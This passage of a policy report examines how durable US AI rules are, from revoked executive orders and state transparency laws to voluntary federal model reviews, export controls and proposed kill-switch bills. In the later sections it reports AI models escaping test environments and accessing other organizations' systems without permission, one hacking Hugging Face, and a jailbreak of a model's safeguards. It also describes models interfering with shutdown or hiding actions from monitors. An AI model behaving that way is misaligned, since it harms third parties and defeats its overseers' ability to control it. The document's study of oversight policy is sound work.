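Lowande and Poznansky also consider whether a later president can reverse what an order has already done. They classified orders that sell land, move property or assign people to a new purpose as hard to reverse. Later presidents revoked 21% of those orders, compared with 30% of the others. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment from local police, and the military scrapped much of it. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back.

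By this standard, the AI reporting duty was easy to reverse. The government could keep the answers it already had, but the duty's value lay in regular updates, which ended with the order. A president who wants a lasting effect would do better to build something, such as a testing laboratory with trained staff, though a successor can still cut its funding or change its purpose.

#### Why the old averages may be too optimistic

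*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript by Thrower, counts amendments as well as revocations. It reports that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked 31%. Presidents were less likely to alter an order when they faced an opposing or unusually united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them. These constraints mattered most for large changes.

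They did little to restrain Trump in 2025. When he first took office in 2017, he revoked eleven of Obama's orders; Obama had revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009. In January and February 2025 Trump revoked 91 of Biden's orders, 67 of them in the same order that ended the AI reporting duty, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. After a year he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, or about 64%, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Lowande and Poznansky's data, which end before Biden's presidency, an order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term.

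In *Swept Away*, Rudalevige (2026) says that revoking a predecessor's directives is standard practice, but that Trump's actions often went further than similar earlier ones. Lawfare expects mass revocations to become normal if the parties keep alternating in power. Anyone drafting an AI order now should probably plan for its repeal the next time the White House changes parties.

#### Who would defend the rule?

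Foster thinks the strength of outside groups explains much of why some policies last. Groups strong enough to get a law through Congress can also defend it later. Weak groups often have to settle for presidential action, which they then can't protect from the next president. Statutes would therefore tend to outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal, although Foster accepts that statutes may also be harder to repeal.

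A policy can strengthen a weak group by helping it grow. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that complied with state law. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew those instructions in 2018, but no crackdown had followed by January 2020. By then the industry had customers, revenue and allies in Congress. Foster's evidence is a mathematical model and this one case study, so his theory is plausible but has not been tested broadly.

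It does fit the AI reports well. They imposed costs on a few powerful companies and created no industry that depended on them. The people who wanted the reports, mainly safety researchers and some officials, had little bargaining power when Trump took office.

### How each kind of rule is undone

| Legal form | How the government can undo it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | Political cost |
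| Agency guidance | The agency withdraws or rewrites it | Sometimes a duty to give adequate reasons |
| Proposed rule | The agency stops work on it | Almost none |
| Final rule | The agency completes a new rulemaking, or Congress disapproves the rule | Public comment, reasons and court review |
| Federal statute | Congress passes another law | Both houses, usually 60 senators, and the president |
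| Federal contract | The agency ends or renegotiates it | Compensation for the contractor |
| State statute | The state repeals it, Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down | The president has no power to repeal it |

**Guidance** is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. An agency can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, according to K&L Gates' *Rollbacks and Repeals* (2024). A new president can also freeze unfinished rules after taking office. Every recent president who took over from the other party has done this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

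**Final rules** are harder to undo because repeal usually requires another round of notice and comment. Courts generally review a repeal as closely as a new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*.

Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect at once. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law program (EELP), notes that courts can still review these rules and cites legal authority for letting agencies skip comment only in emergencies. Rudalevige reports that some of Trump's orders declared regulations no longer in effect. That leaves companies with the same legal doubt as the unenforced chip export rule did.

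#### What *DHS v. Regents* requires

The best-known recent case on reversing a predecessor's policy is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It concerned DACA, a program that let certain immigrants who arrived as children apply for temporary protection from deportation. About 700,000 people used the program. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2012 with a memorandum, without notice and comment, and ended it in 2017 with another memorandum.

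The Court ruled that the department could end DACA but had not explained the decision properly. The attorney general's legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, yet the department also ended the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it. The department had also failed to consider how much people relied on the program. A new secretary gave better reasons nine months later, but the Court would not consider them, because an agency must defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

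*Regents* therefore shows that even an informal policy can survive a hostile president for a while, but not that it is permanent, since the department could have tried again to end it with a fuller explanation. The second Trump White House's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) cites the case and tells agencies to explain how they considered legitimate reliance on a rule.

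Repealing DACA would also have hurt hundreds of thousands of people, whereas repealing the AI reporting duty would not. The companies that had to report would have welcomed repeal, so they had no reason to sue. A safety group would have struggled to show the concrete harm that federal courts require, especially since it had no right to see the confidential reports. A duty to publish information is somewhat easier to defend, because courts sometimes count it as an injury when people lose access to information that the law makes public.

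#### Repeal by Congress

Congress and the president can cancel a final rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which opponents can't filibuster in the Senate, and the president signs it. The rule then counts as never having taken effect, and the agency may not issue a new rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress later authorizes it. A new Congress can use this procedure on rules from the last several months of the previous administration.

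Congress used the Congressional Review Act 20 times before 2025 and 22 times in 2025, according to Harvard EELP's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Some of the targets were unusual, including three federal waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that Congress went beyond the act's text and put many long-settled decisions at risk.

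This reduces how much the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost by never finishing its reporting rule. The review period for Biden's late rules reached back to August 2024, before BIS had published its proposal, so Congress could have cancelled any final version in 2025. Cancellation would also have barred BIS from issuing a similar rule later. By leaving the proposal unfinished, BIS lost the protection of a final rule but avoided that ban. To put a final rule beyond the reach of that review, BIS would have had to propose it months earlier.

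Congress can also bar an agency from spending money to enforce a rule. The rule then remains law but has little effect until the spending restriction expires, usually after a year.

#### Statutes and contracts

A statute is the most durable kind of federal rule, but Congress can set one to expire, as it did with most of the Defense Production Act (DPA). A president can also enforce a permanent statute weakly. Rudalevige points to the law banning TikTok, which Trump repeatedly ordered the attorney general not to enforce even after the Supreme Court upheld it.

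Contracts still bind the government after an election, but an agency can end most federal contracts for its own convenience if it pays for completed work and certain costs. Contracts therefore protect a company's money better than a policy. Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were contractual, and the Pentagon could refuse to continue on those terms.

### How the states copied the disclosure duties

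In February 2024, within months of Biden's order, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which used the order's 10^26 threshold and would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener then introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on transparency, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, but the revocation did not affect California law.

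SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also adopted much of the federal order's definition of danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had listed close equivalents of all three. California added a minimum scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

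| Subject | Biden's order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Report to the Commerce Department | No report |
| Protection of model weights | Detailed report to the Commerce Department | General description in a public safety framework |
| Dangerous abilities | Red-team results | Public summary of risk assessments |
| Large computing clusters | Location and computing power | No report |
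| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Report to the state within 15 days |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's two tiers. Any frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, must publish basic information about each new frontier model. The heavier duties, including the safety framework and the risk summaries, apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

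California's SB 53 fixes one weakness in the BIS proposal. It counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by treating them as separate runs. It still doesn't cover efficient models that need fewer than 10^26 operations.

California's law makes more information public than Biden's order did, but gives the government less advance knowledge. The public can read a company's safety framework, and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But federal officials no longer have a legal right to learn about a training run months before it begins, or to know where the largest computing clusters are. California copied the parts of the order that suit consumer protection and public safety, and left out most of those that served national defense.

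#### How companies responded

Anthropic supported SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis listed the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Some groups might not have updated their positions after recent changes, according to the analysis. In 2024, CCIA had similarly accepted the aim of the BIS rule but asked for lighter requirements.

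OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. SB 53 partly allows this, by letting the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict. After Newsom signed the bill, the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers.

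#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version used the 10^26 threshold and a spending test, and would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

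The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has already opened registration for developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

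The industry split over the New York bill too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. But large developers could accept a second law that resembled the first. Once Hochul agreed on the amendments, both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favorably of the law while asking for a national one.

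Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 required such audits, which let outsiders check whether a company follows its published framework.

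These laws have effects well beyond their own states, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for California. And because the duties are copied across states, a company would still have to satisfy New York and Illinois if California weakened or repealed SB 53. But one act of Congress could override all three laws.

### The attempt to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and directed White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

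Trump's order could not cancel those state laws. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but an executive order can do so only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. The order therefore mostly told agencies to look for powers they might already have.

One of those instructions could have brought back part of what Trump revoked in January 2025. After the Commerce Department produced its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC is not known to have proposed one. Such a standard would be hard to defend in court, because the FCC's main statute covers communication by wire and radio and does not mention AI models. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the statute covers them. Critics who said Biden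 had stretched the DPA could object to an FCC standard on much the same grounds.

The Justice Department set up its litigation task force in January 2026, but the administration's best-documented efforts have concerned other kinds of AI law:

- A federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported. Colorado had already repealed that law. It had also postponed the law in August 2025, months before Trump's order, so the order can't take all the credit.
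- In August the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making it a party to the case.

SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect. The Justice Department has also taken on a different task, forming a group in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

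#### Why the Chamber still wanted a statute

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the December order but asked Congress to make the order's policy permanent. The order might delay or discourage state laws, but it could not override them, and the next president could revoke it on his first day, as Trump had done with Biden's. A company deciding how to build and test models over several years can't rely on a policy that may end in January 2029.

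Business groups first sought a statute and turned to the president when Congress refused, which is close to what Foster's theory predicts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Chamber treated an executive order as a substitute for a statute, and it was the best one available.

The Chamber's position also suggests that opposition to executive AI rules depends heavily on what the rules do. Its members gained from Trump's order, which gave them no new duties. But the Chamber was right about durability, and supporters of AI safety rules have the same reason to prefer a statute.

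Many state officials also want Congress to act. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged it to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They wanted Congress to add protections, while the Chamber mainly wanted it to stop states from adding their own.

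In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill meant to satisfy both sides. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban would probably cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In exchange, federal statute would require disclosure, and a new president could not revoke that requirement on their own.

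## Why did federal model review return in 2026 as a voluntary scheme?

Federal model review returned because Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking. It was voluntary because Trump had promised not to burden AI companies, and some of their leaders lobbied against even a voluntary draft. Companies had less choice than the order suggested. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then held back its next model at the administration's request.

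### What changed the administration's mind

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Earlier language models could also find flaws but struggled to tell whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos Preview could combine several previously unknown flaws into one sophisticated attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

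The main fear was the scale of possible cyberattacks. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes a shift from intrusions by skilled people to automated campaigns that could hit thousands of systems at once. Reports like those Biden had required would have warned officials about a model capable of such campaigns, but wouldn't have helped anyone defend against it. If power companies and banks can use the model before attackers have anything similar, they can find and fix flaws in their own systems.

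The administration also wanted to use the models itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memo telling agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These aims depended on the developers' cooperation, and leading developers were already letting the Commerce Department's AI center test their models voluntarily. Mandatory review would also have needed a statutory basis. The obvious one was the Defense Production Act (DPA), but Republicans had spent 2024 calling Biden's use of it illegal. That history probably made a voluntary scheme more attractive, though the administration's stated reason was that it disliked burdensome regulation.

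### The draft order of May 2026

The White House sent a draft order to companies late on Tuesday, May 19, and planned for Trump to sign it that Thursday in front of AI executives. Under the draft, the Treasury Department would have run the reviews with help from the National Security Agency (NSA) and other cyber agencies. Developers would also have given operators of critical infrastructure early access to their models.

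On May 21, Trump postponed signing the order. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten the American lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also said they could not attend the signing, which reportedly influenced Trump's decision.

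OpenAI supported the draft, SiliconANGLE reported, citing Politico. OpenAI's policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, gives a plausible reason. It argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. A developer could therefore learn something from a government test about whether its model is dangerous.

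Accounts of the draft differ on whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum. According to SiliconANGLE, the draft called on developers to submit models at least 90 days before release. Lennett quotes the draft as letting developers give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing a model with trusted partners, so a developer could choose a shorter period. Lennett's version is more reliable because he quotes the text, and because the signed order contains the same wording with 30 days in place of 90.

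Lennett calls the two documents "nearly identical." Both were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The opponents therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review window by up to 60 days, but did not stop the order or change its basic design. Trump signed it on June 2 without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

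### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), rests on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. It cites no statute that authorizes the reviews.

The order applies to **covered frontier models** but does not define them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cyber officials. He uses a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." Agencies may share the results with developers when they think it appropriate.

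Unlike the 2023 order's compute threshold, this test can catch capable models trained with little compute. But a developer can't run it alone and has to ask the government, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats competitors alike. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the NSA has no basis under the order for designating a model solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

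Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. Many accounts instead describe this as a review before public release. Under the order, a developer that handed over a model on September 1 and allowed the full 30 days would share it with trusted partners on October 1 and release it to the public some time later. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

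The last part of the section provides that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing that section of the order as their authority, which is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The Commerce Department therefore kept its export control powers and used them within two weeks.

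| | 2023 reporting duty | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | DPA, Section 705 | No statute named |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, as a provisional threshold | Those the NSA designates after a classified hacking test |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and red-teaming | Access to the model itself |
| Advance notice | Reports on planned training | None before the developer offers a model |
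| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | None |
| How a president can end it | Revoke the order | Revoke the order |

Access to the model is more useful than a report because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. But the government loses the early warning that Biden's order provided about planned training runs.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It warns that federal systems holding sensitive information about models and cyber threats would be a target for hackers. Critics had raised the same objection to the Commerce Department's reporting rule. Trump's order does require protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider misuse.

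### What happened in June and July

OpenAI said in the order's first week that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, but the administration intervened in two model releases before then.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, which is how the department tells a particular company that it needs a license for specific exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing its new Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm described applying export controls to AI models, and to the use of them, as unprecedented.

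The letter covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company concluded it had to shut off both models for everyone, while its less powerful Claude models stayed available. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Fable returned with stricter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

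Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns about the models with the treasury secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). The concerns were reportedly about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. If so, the government had a legitimate reason to act, but the public can't judge how serious the problem was. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

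Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In a milder public statement, OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part.

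The company that had backed the May draft was now uneasy about the result and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and presented it at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. It did not publish the document. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

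The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Nolan's source said the framework defines neither condition clearly. "National security risks" could include more than the hacking ability that the June order covers. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch.

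During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan takes this to mean that a company's staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examines it. Such a limit could hurt a developer that uses its newest model to write code or do research. It would also address the danger that a powerful model can cause harm inside a company before its public release.

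The framework appears to exclude models with open weights. Their developers avoid review, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the open Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled their developers to take part.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies, because smaller and open-source developers mostly did not get to see the rules, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Without the text, a small developer can't tell whether it should submit a model.

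### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounted to licensing. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. In his view, the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

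Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries more that secrecy makes abuse easy. He says the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened.

Several opponents of Biden's order agree with him about the licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had called the 2023 order a back door to regulation, told Nolan that Trump's approach would probably be "far more arbitrary and burdensome." In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), he suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic."

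In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Cato's Londoño (2026) considers the arrangement worse in some ways than the formal approval that drug makers need. A licensing agency created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back.

The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the framework balances American leadership in AI with cybersecurity, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm analysis. The order's text supports this reply. A developer that declines a review breaks no law, and OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 on its original schedule.

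But the Commerce Department could then have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter it had sent Anthropic. Willfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the maximum penalty for refusing to file the reports Biden required. Conner's description therefore fits what happened in June and July. Whether it also fits the reviews since August is less certain, because little about them is public.

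The evidence also does not support Londoño's suggestion that the government punishes companies for refusing reviews. He reports that Anthropic claimed it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is true, the company was cooperating when Commerce acted. Developers have less reason to take part in a voluntary review if it offers them no protection afterward, except to stay on good terms with the administration.

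Other critics wanted the reviews to be mandatory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, says the order has the basic structure of a workable system but faults Trump for not requiring companies to use it. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." This criticism is consistent with Conner's, because a scheme with no fixed duties can be too weak against a company the president favors and too harsh on one he dislikes.

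### The accord of September 29

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that models being tested had reached outside systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Trump responded with an agreement he called "morally binding." He signed it at the White House with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

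The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI, commits each company to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
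2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers biological and chemical dangers and a model's behavior during training. But the required reports go to each company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no penalties, though a company that publicly promised an audit and never carried one out might face a claim under existing laws for deceiving consumers or investors.

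Musk and Zuckerberg had reportedly fought the draft order in May, yet both signed the accord. It asks for controls that large developers can design themselves, with an auditor they choose, and it does not delay releases. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and Sacks praising the companies for "accepting responsibility." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

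### Does a voluntary scheme avoid the legal objections?

If participation is truly voluntary, the scheme avoids most of the legal objections. The president needs no statute to ask a company for help, so the dispute over Section 705 of the DPA does not arise. A company that chooses to share its model can't easily complain of compelled speech. It could still have a claim over its trade secrets if the government broke a promise of confidentiality.

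The objections return in a different form if officials pressure developers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. A developer could use that precedent if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers before its release. It would help much less against a request to delay a model because of its hacking ability, which is unrelated to anyone's views.

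Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The order expressly gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government. A company that agrees to a request made by phone has no formal decision to appeal, and if permission to launch comes two weeks later, a lawsuit would achieve little.

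Export controls give the administration a statute to rely on, but they raise the new legal question of whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic got the June directive lifted through talks, which left that question unanswered. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The administration avoided the arguments over Biden's order partly by using this power, which is harder for companies to contest.

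### Would it survive a new president?

The next president could easily revoke Executive Order 14409. The public has never seen the framework, so the president could also change it without telling them. Still, some form of model review is more likely to survive than the 2023 reporting requirement was.

Research on executive orders suggests that disagreement between presidents is the most reliable predictor of revocation, but both parties now show some support for early testing. Conner wants Congress to set clear procedures and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency. Both object mainly to who controls the reviews and how secret they are. A Democratic president who shared their views would probably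 rewrite the scheme instead of ending it.

The scheme may also have stronger defenders than Biden's reports had. Large developers could come to value a government review that reassures customers and that smaller competitors struggle to get. The NSA will have trained staff and classified tests, which a new president would have little reason to discard. But if companies see the reviews as a way to punish disfavored developers, they may lobby for repeal.

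The accord has no legal force, so a new president would have no binding rule to revoke, and any company can leave at any time. But its third layer has firmer backing in Illinois, where the state's audit requirement will apply whether or not the accord survives.

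## Why do some AI companies now ask Congress for emergency powers?

Anthropic and Microsoft want Congress to let the government stop dangerous AI models, largely because the government already does so without clear rules. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two strongest models for 18 days, until the company negotiated an end to the restriction. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would require Commerce to persuade a judge before blocking a model. In December, Microsoft asked for a law that would let the government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. Two House members had already introduced a shutdown bill in July.

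### The House shutdown bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

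The bill calls this an "emergency authority," but the president would not have to declare an emergency. The secretary would have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. One type of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other types require no harm, such as a model interfering with a shutdown command, hiding an action from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition would cover a coding agent that left one step out of its log to get past a monitor. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a full shutdown over a missing log entry would be hard to defend, but the secretary could still order something milder.

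The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, measured at cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A start-up with little revenue would also be exempt, however dangerous its model, but the department would update these definitions every year.

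An order would have no end date. If the secretary issued one on March 1, the company would have until March 3 to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also take the order to the D.C. Circuit by April 30, but the bill gives the court no deadline for ruling. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion over those 60 days, whereas the maximum fine for refusing to file the reports Biden demanded was $10,000.

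*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two events. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and then hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The other was the June shutdown, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law."

H.R. 9917 fits neither event well. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and OpenAI's model escaped during a test, though the department could argue that the test ended when the model reached another company's computers. In Anthropic's case, Commerce acted on a risk, but the bill applies only after an incident. The bill also leaves the export control power in place, so Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June.

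### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. These thresholds follow California's SB 53, which uses them to decide what a company must disclose.

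Commerce would have to take its case to the federal district court in Washington. No other agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

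| | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has already occurred | A catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
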